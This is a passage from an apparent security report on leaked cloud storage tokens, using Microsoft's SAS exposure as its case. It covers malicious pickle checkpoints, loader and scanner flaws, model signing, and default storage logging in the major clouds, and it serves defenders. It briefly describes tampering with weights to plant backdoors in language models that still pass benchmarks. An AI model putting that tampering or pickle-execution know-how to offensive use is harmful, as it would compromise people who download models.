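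Signed links are harder for a scanner to judge than passwords. A working password in a public repository is always a mistake, but a link to a public model is supposed to be there, so the scanner has to work out whether it grants more access than its owner intended. An account SAS link includes its permissions and expiry date, which let the scanner judge much of this without opening the link. For example, a download link that allows deletion and lasts until 2051 looks wrong.

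### Why scanning failed

Microsoft supplied GitHub with a detector for SAS tokens that, according to Microsoft, flagged links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. But the researchers' link pointed to models they meant to publish, and the sensitive files were elsewhere in the account. A detector that checked only the link's destination would have missed them.

Microsoft also had a second system, which rescans the full history of every public repository that belongs to Microsoft or its affiliates. This system found the link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive, and the token stayed public until Wiz reported it.

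Microsoft says that it has fixed the root cause of this error, but it doesn't say what the cause was, whether a person or a program dismissed the finding, or when. The date matters because correct handling could have prevented nearly all of the exposure if the system found the link soon after the first commit, but would have made little difference if it found the link in June 2023. A reviewer may have seen a download link in a project that existed to offer downloads and assumed it was harmless, but this is a guess.

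After the leak, Microsoft expanded its GitHub detector to cover any SAS token that might have excessive permissions or too long a lifetime. It also said its own rescanning system was now confirmed to detect and properly report all such tokens.

In 2023, Trend Micro found an overly permissive service SAS token in another public Microsoft repository, in a download link for PC Manager, a Windows maintenance program. The repository had contained such links since November 4, 2022. The one Trend Micro examined led to an installer with September 18, 2023 in its file name, the day Microsoft published its account of the earlier leak. The token let its holder read, write, delete and list files in a 384 GB container until March 2024.

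The address in that link didn't use Azure's usual domain name, so a scanner that looks for that domain would have missed it. Trend Micro recommends searching for the token's fields instead, whatever the address. It isn't known whether the unusual address is why the link stayed online, or whether Microsoft's system had flagged it.

Trend Micro found a second token of the same kind behind the download button on PC Manager's official website. Scanning code repositories may miss a link that a website produces only when a visitor clicks. Microsoft first replaced the token with a read-only one and later sent users to its app store instead.

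GitHub has since added push protection, which checks a commit before publishing it and blocks the upload if it contains a credential. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitHub's new push protection changes* reports that GitHub turned this on by default for public repositories but still lets users ignore the warning. GitHub applies it only to credential formats that it can identify with confidence. Push protection should stop many accidental leaks, but it would help less in a case like this one, because a researcher who means to publish a link has an obvious reason to dismiss the warning.

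### How common leaked credentials are

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 measure how often developers publish credentials of any kind and how long the credentials keep working. None of the surveys described here gives a separate figure for storage links that give access to a whole account.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest count: 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells software that scans for leaked credentials, uses fixed patterns to find credentials with a known format and machine learning to find the rest, such as passwords. It found at least one credential in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025.

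The totals depend heavily on the method. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, calls GitGuardian's work a vendor measurement, not a census, and notes that detecting a credential doesn't prove it worked. The paper quotes GitGuardian's original 2024 figure of 23.8 million. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021. The 34% increase implies a revised 2024 figure of about 21.4 million, so the new filter removed about a tenth of that year's total. GitHub's scanning found 39 million leaked credentials in 2024, according to Tech Monitor. GitHub also scans private repositories for paying customers, which may explain part of the difference.

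A smaller study, *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence because its researchers checked that the credentials worked. They ran TruffleHog on a September 2025 archive of everything a browser loads when it opens the landing pages of about 10 million websites. They then sent harmless test requests to the providers to check whether the credentials were valid, and 1,748 of about 2 million candidates worked.

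Those included 283 Amazon credentials and 73 for Azure. The Amazon credentials appeared on 4,693 websites, since a single script can put the same credential on every site that uses it. One set belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system and gave full access to several of its Amazon services.

The totals from Demir and colleagues are a lower bound. They tested credentials for only 14 services, excluding Google Cloud. They checked the Azure credentials with Microsoft's sign-in service, which doesn't handle SAS tokens, so the 73 don't include links like the one in the Microsoft case.

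They also looked for the same credentials in older copies of the websites. On average, a credential had been public for 12 months, and the longest exposure reached the study's limit of five years. Microsoft's link was public for 35 months, about three times the average. Amazon and Azure credentials tended to disappear sooner than others, possibly because the providers or their customers found and revoked them faster.

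After the researchers notified the affected organizations, about half of the exposed credentials disappeared from the websites within two weeks. Only 26% of all the credentials stopped working in that time, although 55% of the Amazon credentials did. Many organizations had deleted the visible copy but left the credential active.

GitGuardian found even slower revocation on GitHub. It retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian says teams are afraid of breaking the software that uses a credential, a fear that also makes Azure customers hesitate to rotate an account key. However, its figures cover all kinds of credentials, and the website study suggests that cloud credentials may be revoked faster.

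The main evidence on AI companies in particular is Wiz's *Exposure Report*, which SecureWorld covered in *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (November 2025). Wiz took the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, dropped the few with no presence on GitHub, and found verified leaks at 65% of the rest. Wiz doesn't give the number of companies with leaks, but it must be around 30.

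The 65% figure comes from an unusually thorough search. Wiz looked through old commits, deleted copies of repositories, automated job logs and the personal repositories of people connected with each company. It counted a company if it found one leak in any of these places, and it doesn't explain how it verified the credentials. Most of these companies had a leak that a determined searcher could find, but that doesn't mean most of them have exposed their models. Wiz found a leak at one company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, but none at another with 60 public repositories.

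One of the leaks was a company's access token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Wiz found the token in a deleted copy of a repository, and it gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service that tracks training runs. These keys exposed the training data for many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies never reached them or got no reply.

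## What write access to model files makes possible

A read-only link lets a stranger copy the owner's data, and a link that also allows overwriting lets them attack everyone who later downloads from the same address. The token that Microsoft's researchers published allowed overwriting. Wiz pointed out that the project's instructions were to download a .ckpt model file and feed it into a script. The file used Python's pickle format, so an intruder could have added code to every model in the account, and that code would have run on the machine of anyone who followed the instructions.

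### Which library the files came from

These .ckpt files almost certainly did not come from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, although Wiz describes .ckpt as a TensorFlow format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five libraries save models. TensorFlow's training checkpoints contain raw data, while PyTorch, a rival library, saves its files with pickle. Microsoft's researchers built their models from standard PyTorch designs. The documentation for robustness, a Python library for training and loading such models, also describes its checkpoint loader in terms of PyTorch modules.

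The correction supports Wiz's warning, because the attack Wiz described would work on a PyTorch file but not on a TensorFlow checkpoint of raw numbers.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions import a function by name and call it. Harmless files need this too, because rebuilding a model may require a library function that turns stored values into a tensor (an array of numbers). But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so the file's creator can choose one that runs commands on the computer that loads it.

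Malicious code in a pickle checkpoint runs while the file is loading, before the model produces any output, and has the same permissions as the program that loads it. On a training cluster, those may include access to the storage account, so one bad checkpoint could expose the other checkpoints stored there. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites the case of a ByteDance intern who attacked large training runs, partly by inserting such code into checkpoints.

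Security specialists have warned about pickle since 2011, but it is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Some of these repositories also offered a copy of the model in a safer format. Developers often leave the old pickle file in place after converting a model.

### Weights-only loading

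PyTorch has a restricted loading mode called weights-only loading. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this mode imports and calls only functions on an approved list, which are enough to rebuild ordinary tensors and a few simple types. If a file names any other function, loading stops with an error. Weights-only loading has been the default since version 2.6, except in programs that supply their own pickle module.

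Users can turn the restriction off. The error message says that loading will probably succeed without it, but warns them to do this only if they trust the file's source. The warning gives little protection against an overwritten file, because the user already trusts the source. A company can set an environment variable that forces weights-only loading in all its PyTorch programs, but some harmless models will then fail to load. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one file that the restricted loader would refuse by default. Some libraries avoid such failures by turning the restriction off for their users.

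The restricted loader has also had flaws. In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run commands even with the restriction on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. PyTorch fixed this in 2.6.0. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another flaw, fixed in 2.10.0, that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. Updates don't reach everyone at once. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a page on the same flaw, lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable.

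Scanners inspect a pickle file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan. *DITTO* (2026), which proposes a new scanner, notes that a malicious file can escape detection if the scanner and PyTorch read it differently. Kellas and colleagues got two test files past two leading scanners. Their tool analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need, and allows only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test, but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

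### The safetensors format

The safetensors format leaves out instructions to call functions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file that consists of a header, which lists the tensors, and the raw numbers. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use it to save models.

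PyTorch's *Security Policy* calls safetensors the safest option but the most restricted in what it supports. A safetensors file holds the weights but not the code that runs the model, so the user must get that code elsewhere. If an intruder can overwrite the code, a safe weights file doesn't protect the user.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. They found six previously unknown flaws in tools advertised as restoring complete models securely, and each flaw let an attacker run code. These flaws are a good reason to distrust labels such as "safe mode", but they are weaker evidence against safetensors, which isn't designed to restore a complete model.

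### Altered weights

An intruder with write access can change a model's weights even if the model is stored as safetensors or loaded in weights-only mode. The altered file contains no code and loads normally, but the model behaves differently. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that edited versions of three small language models misbehaved on chosen inputs while their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied hidden changes of this kind in 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families.

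A developer therefore can't clear a suspect checkpoint just by running the usual tests. They need to confirm that it is the same file the training job wrote.

### The PC Manager downloads

Trend Micro found two SAS tokens in PC Manager's download links and reported each one separately. The stored files were software installers rather than models, but a stranger could likewise have replaced a file that users trusted.

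The first report, ZDI-23-1527, concerned WinGet, a Microsoft tool that downloads and installs programs. WinGet reads an installer's address and SHA-256 hash from a public file on GitHub. An intruder with the token could have replaced the installer in Azure but not the hash on GitHub, so WinGet would have warned the user that the installer didn't match the hash. Trend Micro cautions that some users might have continued anyway because they trusted the source.

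The second report, ZDI-23-1528, concerned the download button on the program's official website. Trend Micro considered this case more serious and described no comparable hash check. Some releases also updated themselves by default, so a malicious replacement could have reached people who had already installed the program. The storage account held no signing certificates, so an intruder could not have used it to sign a fake installer as Microsoft.

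The researchers confirmed that the second token gave them full access to its container, and they measured the containers behind both tokens. They made no unauthorized changes to other people's data, so they didn't test whether a replaced release would have spread through automatic updates. It is unclear from their wording whether they uploaded a harmless file of their own to test the write permission. They report no sign that anyone else had tampered with the releases.

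Microsoft has since told researchers not to use a token to access data that isn't theirs. Doing so breaks the rules of its bug bounty program. Researchers can report a suspicious token without testing it, and Microsoft will investigate.

### Read-only links and separate hashes

The simplest defense is to make public download links read-only. This doesn't protect a bucket that a training job must write to, because an intruder who steals the job's credential can overwrite its checkpoints. Versioning may let the owner restore the original files, but only after somebody notices the change.

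A SHA-256 hash can reveal the change, because even a small edit to a checkpoint gives it a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The owner should publish the hash somewhere that the storage credential doesn't give access to, as WinGet does.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a similar check for KServe, an open-source system that downloads models and runs them on server clusters. The operator would put the expected hash in the model's configuration, and KServe would not run a download whose hash didn't match. For a model with many files, the expected hash would cover a list of the files' hashes. In Kliukovkin's measurements, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

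A hash is less useful if it is published after the files were exposed. A researcher uploaded the models from the Microsoft exposure to Hugging Face on July 7, 2023, two weeks after Microsoft revoked the token, according to the history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). Hugging Face displays a hash for each file, including the 205 MB file on its page *robust-imagenet-models / resnet50_linf_eps1.0.ckpt*. Anyone with an older copy from Azure can compare its hash with the one displayed. A match would show that the copies are identical, but it wouldn't rule out tampering before the upload.

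### Checking a download in two ways

A digital signature lets the owner store a file and the proof that it is unchanged in the same bucket. The owner signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the public key doesn't help anyone create a valid signature.

Suppose a lab stores a checkpoint, F, in a bucket. Beside it are two small files that contain its hash and a signature:

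h = H(F)

s = Sign(private key, h)

H is SHA-256. The lab keeps the private key on a separate system, and the consumer got the public key from the lab before the attack.

An intruder with write access to the bucket replaces F with an altered checkpoint, F′. They also compute its hash, h′ = H(F′), and replace h with h′. The consumer downloads everything in the bucket and first checks the hash:

H(F′) = h′

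The altered checkpoint passes the hash check because the values match. The check would have caught an accidental download error, but the intruder can compute a correct hash for any file.

The consumer then checks the signature:

Verify(public key, H(F′), s) = false

This check fails because the lab signed h, and the altered file has a different hash. The intruder can overwrite the signature too, but can't make one that matches the lab's public key without the private key, which was never in the bucket.

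| What the intruder replaces | Check against the hash in the bucket | Check against the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint only | Fails | Fails |
| Checkpoint and hash | Passes | Fails |
| Checkpoint, hash and signature | Passes | Fails |

The second check works only if the consumer gets the public key from outside the bucket and rejects files with no signature. Otherwise, the intruder could supply their own public key or delete the signature. The intruder could also restore an older checkpoint with its genuine signature, and both checks would pass. To prevent this, the consumer needs to know which version to expect, for example from a hash stored elsewhere.

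### Model signing in practice

Developers can now sign models of any format or size with a free tool. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced its first stable release for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. They recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uses the model.

A lab that signs models must protect its private key, which could leak like any other long-lived secret. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, describes a way to avoid keeping one. The training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log, where the lab can look for signatures it didn't authorize. Anyone using the model can check that the certificate names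 the identity they expect, even after it expires.

NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its own catalog, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that adoption of signing is limited and that there is no standard way to verify models across platforms. Kliukovkin adds that systems that download models still don't check signatures automatically, so a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it by hand.

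Developers may also sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when they sign the weights but not the accompanying templates and settings. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but according to the paper, developers rarely do this on open model-sharing sites.

A signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before the lab signed the model. If an intruder alters a checkpoint in the training bucket and the job resumes from it, the lab may later sign a model trained from the altered file. The training job can catch this by hashing each checkpoint before upload, storing the hash outside the bucket, and checking the file against that hash before resuming.

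## Which object reads and writes the major clouds record by default

A hash or signature can show that someone has changed a checkpoint but not who did it, and it can't reveal a theft. To investigate tampering or theft, the owner needs a log of requests to the storage.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all log changes to storage settings by default, but none of them logs reads and writes of stored objects until the customer turns that logging on. If the customer turns it on after an incident, the log won't include the reads and writes that happened before then.

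| | Amazon S3 | Azure Blob Storage | Google Cloud Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On from the start | Management events | Activity log of management events; usage totals | Admin Activity log of changes to settings |
| Off until the customer enables it | Data events | Resource logs of reads, writes and deletions | Data Access logs of object reads and writes, and of reads of settings |
| Narrowest scope | Objects whose names share a prefix | One storage account | One project |
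| Broadest scope | Whole organization | Many accounts, through Azure Policy | Whole organization |
| Price of data events | $0.10 per 100,000, plus log storage | By the gigabyte | Charges beyond a free allotment |
| How long records last | Management events: 90 days. Data events: as long as the customer keeps the log files | Activity log: 90 days. Resource logs: set where the customer stores them | Set where the customer stores them; copies can go to longer-term storage |

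In all three clouds, the customer who turns on the logs pays for them, even when they record requests from a stranger with a leaked link.

### Amazon

CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records management events in every account from the start. According to AWS, customers can search the last 90 days of these events for free in a view called Event history. The Microsoft exposure lasted almost three years, much longer than those 90 days.

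Customers can keep management events for longer by creating a trail, a standing instruction to copy events into a bucket. The first copy of management events is free apart from storage charges. Further copies cost $2.00 per 100,000 events, 20 times the price of data events.

By default, a new AWS CloudTrail trail doesn't log object reads (GetObject), writes (PutObject), deletions (DeleteObject) or any other data events. AWS's *Logging data events* says the customer must explicitly add each resource type they want to log. They can log every bucket, one bucket or only objects whose names begin with a given prefix, and they can limit the log to reads, writes or particular operations.

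Logging only selected buckets saves money but can leave gaps. In one of AWS's examples, a customer sets a trail to log a single bucket, and CloudTrail records an upload to that bucket but not to a second one. If a lab lists its checkpoint buckets by name and an engineer later creates another, the trail won't cover the new one until somebody adds it.

Customers who have turned on object logging can also look for the data events in the wrong place. AWS's support article *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* explains that Event history never shows data events, so customers have to search the log files that the trail delivers. Somebody who checks only Event history after a suspected theft will find no reads, even if some occurred.

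Amazon's second kind of log, the server access log, is also off by default, and the customer turns it on for one bucket at a time. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, these logs cost nothing beyond storage, but AWS recommends CloudTrail for recording actions on buckets and objects. CloudTrail delivers data events about every five minutes, while server access logs take up to a few hours to arrive. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* warns that some access logs may occasionally never arrive.

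Since June 2026, customers have also been able to send server access logs to CloudWatch Logs, Amazon's service for searching logs and setting alarms on them. Delivery to an ordinary bucket remains free, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026).

### Amazon's faster storage class

CloudTrail can now log reads and writes of objects in S3 Express One Zone, a faster storage class that a lab might choose to save checkpoints faster. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024) announced the change on July 9, 2024. Older documentation is misleading because CloudTrail could previously log the creation and deletion of these buckets but not reads and writes of the objects in them.

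The customer still has to turn on logging for objects in S3 Express. CloudTrail treats these objects as a separate type of resource, so a trail that logs only objects in ordinary buckets will miss them. The customer also has to use advanced event selectors, the more detailed of CloudTrail's two ways to choose events, according to AWS's guide to S3 Express buckets.

In July 2025, the edition of AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* for its China regions still said that CloudTrail did not support object logging for S3 Express. The page may have been out of date, or the feature may not have reached those regions. The statement no longer applies in other regions.

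### Microsoft

Azure's activity log records management events, such as the creation of a storage account, and keeps them for 90 days. Azure also collects metrics automatically, such as the total number of requests or the amount of data leaving an account.

Azure's resource logs cover blob reads, writes and deletions. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure doesn't collect or store these logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies what to log and where to send it. Each resource needs its own setting, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings and resource logs*, so a company with 50 storage accounts needs 50 settings, although it can use Azure Policy to create and maintain them.

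The diagnostic setting has separate categories for reads, writes and deletions. It applies to all the blobs in an account, so a lab can't use it to log only one container. A lab that sends its logs to Log Analytics, Azure's search tool for logs, can filter out unwanted entries as they arrive.

The logs can't go into the storage account they cover, because writing each entry would create another entry. The customer chooses how long to keep them, using a lifecycle policy if they go to another storage account or a retention setting if they go to Log Analytics.

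An owner who hasn't turned on resource logs can still use the metrics to watch for large downloads. Microsoft suggests an alert when more than 500 GiB leaves Blob Storage in one day. The 810 GB serving copy of a 405-billion-parameter model is 754 GiB, so a thief who took it in a day would trigger the alert. A thief who spread the download evenly over two days would stay below the limit unless other traffic pushed the daily total over it. The alert is also of little use on an account that legitimately sends out terabytes a day.

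### Google

Google's Admin Activity log records changes such as creating a bucket or setting who can use it, and customers can't turn it off. Reads and writes of objects go in the Data Access logs. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says these are off by default for every service except some parts of BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Google recommends turning them on where possible, partly because they help its support staff solve customers' problems.

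The Data Access logs also cover requests that only read settings. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* puts listing buckets and reading their permissions in this group, so Google doesn't log either by default. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* classes all operations on bucket settings as management events, which Amazon logs by default. An intruder who checks bucket settings before touching any files is therefore more likely to leave a trace on Amazon.

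A Google customer can turn on Data Access logs for a project, for a folder of projects or for the whole organization. A setting for the organization covers both existing and future projects, and a project's administrators can't switch it off. This avoids the gap that a list of named buckets leaves on Amazon. (Amazon customers can close it too, with an organization-wide trail that logs every bucket.)

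Google's logging has a different gap because Google allows exemptions for particular users or programs at each level, and a project's exemptions add to the organization's. Someone who can edit a project's access policy could exempt an account and then use it to read checkpoints without creating Data Access entries. The policy change should appear in the Admin Activity log, so a company that relies on organization-wide logging also needs an alert for new exemptions.

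### Why the logs are off

Volume is the likely reason for these defaults. AWS notes that data events are often numerous, and Google warns that Data Access logs can push a project past its free allotment of logging. Amazon's published price can be used to estimate what this logging would cost an AI developer.

Amazon charges by the number of events, regardless of how much data each request moves. If a training job writes a 5 TB checkpoint in parts of 64 MB, then:

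5 TB ÷ 64 MB ≈ 78,000 events

78,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 ≈ $0.08

This calculation assumes that Amazon logs one event for each part. Google lists the creation of each part among its logged writes, and Microsoft's sample query for counting writes includes uploads of single blocks, so the number of entries should be similar in all three clouds. Starting and finishing each upload adds two requests per object, so a checkpoint of 1,000 objects generates 2,000 extra events, which cost a fifth of a cent.

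Saving a checkpoint of this size every hour for 30 days would produce about 56 million events and cost $56 to log. An intruder who downloaded the 810 GB serving copy in 64 MB pieces would create about 12,700 events, which would cost the owner just over one cent to log.

Training data can cost far more to log than checkpoints, because it often consists of many small files. A job that reads 100 million images ten times each makes a billion requests, which cost $1,000 to log. At 100 KB per image, the job reads 20 times as much data as a 5 TB checkpoint contains, but costs 12,800 times as much to log.

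A lab can reduce that cost by packing the images into larger files. With 1,000 images in each file, the same ten passes take a million reads, which cost $1 to log. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* also suggests leaving HeadObject requests, which look up an object's details without downloading it, out of the logs.

Log volume is therefore a poor reason to leave checkpoints unlogged, though it does justify not logging every dataset read. But Amazon can't easily tell which buckets contain checkpoints, and logging everything by default would give some customers large, unexpected bills.

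Customers can also pay twice by accident, because AWS charges for both copies when an organization-wide trail and an account's own trail record the same data events.

### What it costs to store and search the logs

The charge for recording an event doesn't include storing it. To estimate the storage cost, suppose each event takes up 2,000 bytes before compression. AWS says CloudTrail logs typically expand to between five and ten times their compressed size, so at the lower ratio each event takes up 400 bytes in storage.

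The table uses the rates for CloudTrail Lake, Amazon's own database for these logs, of $0.023 per GB per month to store compressed logs and $0.005 per GB to search them. Lake includes the first year of storage in a higher fee for adding the data, so these rates are only a guide to the cost of keeping the logs elsewhere.

| Activity | Events | Recording | Storage per month | One full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
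| Writing one 5 TB checkpoint | 78,000 | $0.08 | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent |
| Writing one every hour for 30 days | 56 million | $56 | $0.48 | $0.10 |
| A billion dataset reads | 1 billion | $1,000 | $8.60 | $1.90 |

Storing the log records of the billion dataset reads for a year would have cost about $100, a tenth of the price of recording them. If the assumed event size is wrong, these figures would change, but storage would be unlikely to become the main cost.

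Amazon closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on May 31, 2026, and AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* directs them to CloudWatch. They can also leave the logs in a bucket and search them with Athena, an Amazon service that runs database queries directly on stored files. Athena queries cost less if they specify a date, because Athena can then skip the files for other days.

AWS suggests moving logs in a bucket to cheaper storage after 90 days, moving them again after 180 days and after a year, and optionally deleting them after seven years. After the 180-day move, the customer has to restore the files before searching them. An investigator looking into a year-old exposure should allow time for the restore.

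CloudWatch is more convenient for alarms and frequent searches. In December 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a central way to set up the collection of CloudTrail events in CloudWatch for all accounts in an organization. Sending events there directly costs $0.75 per GB before compression ($0.25 for delivery and $0.50 for ingestion). At 2,000 bytes per event, logging the billion reads this way would cost about $1,400, and logging a checkpoint would still cost only 11 cents.

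Amazon has also tried to make large logs easier to read. In November 2025, it introduced five-minute summaries of data events, which show patterns such as how often people access the data (AWS, 2025). The summaries cost $0.03 per 100,000 events on top of the usual charge.

Microsoft charges by the size of the log. Azure adds an export charge for resource logs sent to a storage account, and Microsoft lists all three categories of blob log as subject to it. Logs sent to Log Analytics have no separate export charge, but the customer pays for the data ingested. According to Microsoft, the first 5 GB each month are free in one pricing tier. At 2,000 bytes per entry, that would cover the logs for 32 writes of a 5 TB checkpoint.

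Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* warns that Log Analytics can be expensive for busy accounts. Customers who search their logs only occasionally may save money by exporting them to a storage account and querying them there.

Microsoft says it began charging for exports of some Azure resource logs in 2022 and extended the charge to the remaining resource types in May 2026. The extension probably didn't affect blob logs, because Microsoft already marked them as chargeable in 2024.

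### Logging checkpoints separately

A lab should log every read, write and deletion of its checkpoints, since this costs little. It needs to keep the checkpoints where it can log them separately, to avoid also paying to log billions of dataset reads.

How far checkpoints have to be separated from other data depends on the cloud. On Amazon, a separate prefix within a shared bucket is enough, though a separate bucket is easier to manage. On Azure, checkpoints need their own storage account because the diagnostic setting covers all the blobs in an account. On Google, they need their own project.

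For Google customers, keeping checkpoints and training data in separate projects is safer than keeping them in one project and exempting the program that loads training data from logging. The exemption would remove most of the log volume, but if an intruder stole that program's credentials, the log would omit the intruder's requests too.

All three clouds let labs record writes and deletions in a dataset without recording reads. Labs usually write a dataset far less often than they read it, so this costs little and can still help an investigator find out who altered or deleted training data, though it wouldn't reveal who copied it. On Amazon, server access logs can help show who did, without a charge per event, if the lab can accept delays and occasional missing entries.

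### What security benchmarks require

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes checklists of secure settings, called benchmarks, that many companies use in audits. Level 1 items are basic precautions, and Level 2 items are for organizations that need stronger security and will accept more cost or inconvenience.

Version 2.0.0 of the CIS benchmark for Azure, which newer versions have replaced, recommends logging read, write and delete requests for blobs. *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, the security company Tenable's copy of the item, places it in Level 2, so a company that follows only Level 1 can pass an audit against that version without logging any access to its checkpoints. CIS's benchmarks for Amazon and Google also recommend logging object reads and writes.

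According to the Azure item, logging can greatly increase storage costs, and customers should not enable it before working out whether they need it. This is sensible advice for an account full of small, frequently accessed files. But an account that holds only checkpoints produces few log entries for the amount of data it stores, so a lab has little reason to treat logging there as optional.

No published survey appears to measure how many organizations log object reads and writes. Counting the companies that have turned on CloudTrail or the Azure activity log wouldn't show this, because both can be on without recording any downloads.

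## What storage logs show once they are switched on

If a lab has turned on logging for its checkpoints and later finds that someone else has a copy of one, an investigator can look up every recorded read of the files. Each entry includes the time, the caller's network address and some information about the credential. It can identify the caller's account if they signed in, but may identify only the link if they used a shared one.

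### Azure records the token's hash

This table shows part of an invented entry from Azure's resource logs. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* defines the fields.

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| time | 2026-12-01T09:14:22Z | When Azure received the request |
| operationName | GetBlob | The caller read an object |
| objectKey | /examplelab/checkpoints/part-0412 | Which object |
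| identity type | SAS Key | The caller used a SAS token |
| tokenHash | key1(...),SasSignature(...) | Which account key signed the token, and a hash of the signature |
| callerIpAddress | 198.51.100.7:50312 | The caller's address and port |
| userAgentHeader | AzCopy | The program the caller apparently used |
| downloadRange | bytes=0-67108863 | The caller asked for the first 64 MiB |
| responseBodySize | 67108864 | How many bytes Azure sent |

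Programs often fetch a large file in pieces, so the investigator has to add up the response sizes to learn how much a caller downloaded. The program name in the log is only a hint, because the caller's software supplies it and an intruder can change it.

For security reasons, Azure logs a SHA-256 hash of the SAS token's signature instead of the token. Nobody can use the hash to download files, but the lab can hash the signatures of the tokens it has issued and look for a match. According to Microsoft, the lab must decode each signature before hashing it, because web addresses replace some characters with codes. If the lab has a complete list of its tokens and none match, somebody else has probably signed the logged token with the account key.

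*Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that a token's hash stays the same even when requests come from different addresses. An investigator who finds one suspicious download can therefore find everything else anyone did with the same token while logging was on.

The hash doesn't identify the caller, because a SAS token contains no information about who is using it. Microsoft suggests keeping a record of which token went to which recipient. With that record, a lab that gives five partners separate tokens can tell from the hash whose token the caller used, but not whether the partner or a thief used it. If the lab publishes one token for everybody, as Microsoft's researchers did, all the downloads have the same hash.

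An unused token doesn't appear in the log, because Azure doesn't record the signing of tokens. The log contains more information about user delegation tokens, because their creator must first request a key from Azure. Azed and colleagues show that the log records this request as GetUserDelegationKey, with the requester's name. One key can sign many tokens, so the entry shows who could have created tokens but not how many they made.

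If the caller signs in through Entra ID, the log records their account ID. Microsoft recommends this ID over a user name, which may be missing for programs and for people from other organizations. A training job's account identifies only the job, so the investigator still has to find out who could use its credentials.

### Misleading entries on Azure

The authentication type logged for a single request can point to the wrong credential. Azed and colleagues describe an example in Azure Storage Explorer, Microsoft's desktop program for managing stored files. When someone connects with an account key, the log shows the account key when they list files but a SAS token when they download one. An investigator who looks only at the downloads might search for a leaked token when the intruder has the account key and can sign as many tokens as they like. Reading the earlier entries from the same session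 avoids this mistake.

According to Microsoft's guidance on blocking the account key, metrics and logs don't distinguish user delegation tokens from other shared access tokens. But Microsoft also lists DelegationSas as a separate authentication type in its metrics, and Azed and colleagues search the logs for it. An administrator can check by making a test request with a user delegation token and seeing how it appears in the metrics and logs.

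Azed and colleagues also suggest watching the activity log for anyone enabling shared-key access. New accounts allow this access by default, although Azed and colleagues say it is off, so on many accounts an intruder can sign tokens without triggering this alert.

The activity log is still useful for explaining how an intruder gained access. Azed and colleagues describe a scenario in which an intruder has taken over an employee's account. The activity log shows the employee's account giving storage roles to a second account, and the resource logs show the second account reading three files. The sign-in logs connect the two accounts because the intruder used the same address for both. Requests made with SAS tokens don't appear in the sign-in logs, so an investigator who checks only those would miss any download through a leaked link.

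### Mitiga's finding about Google Cloud

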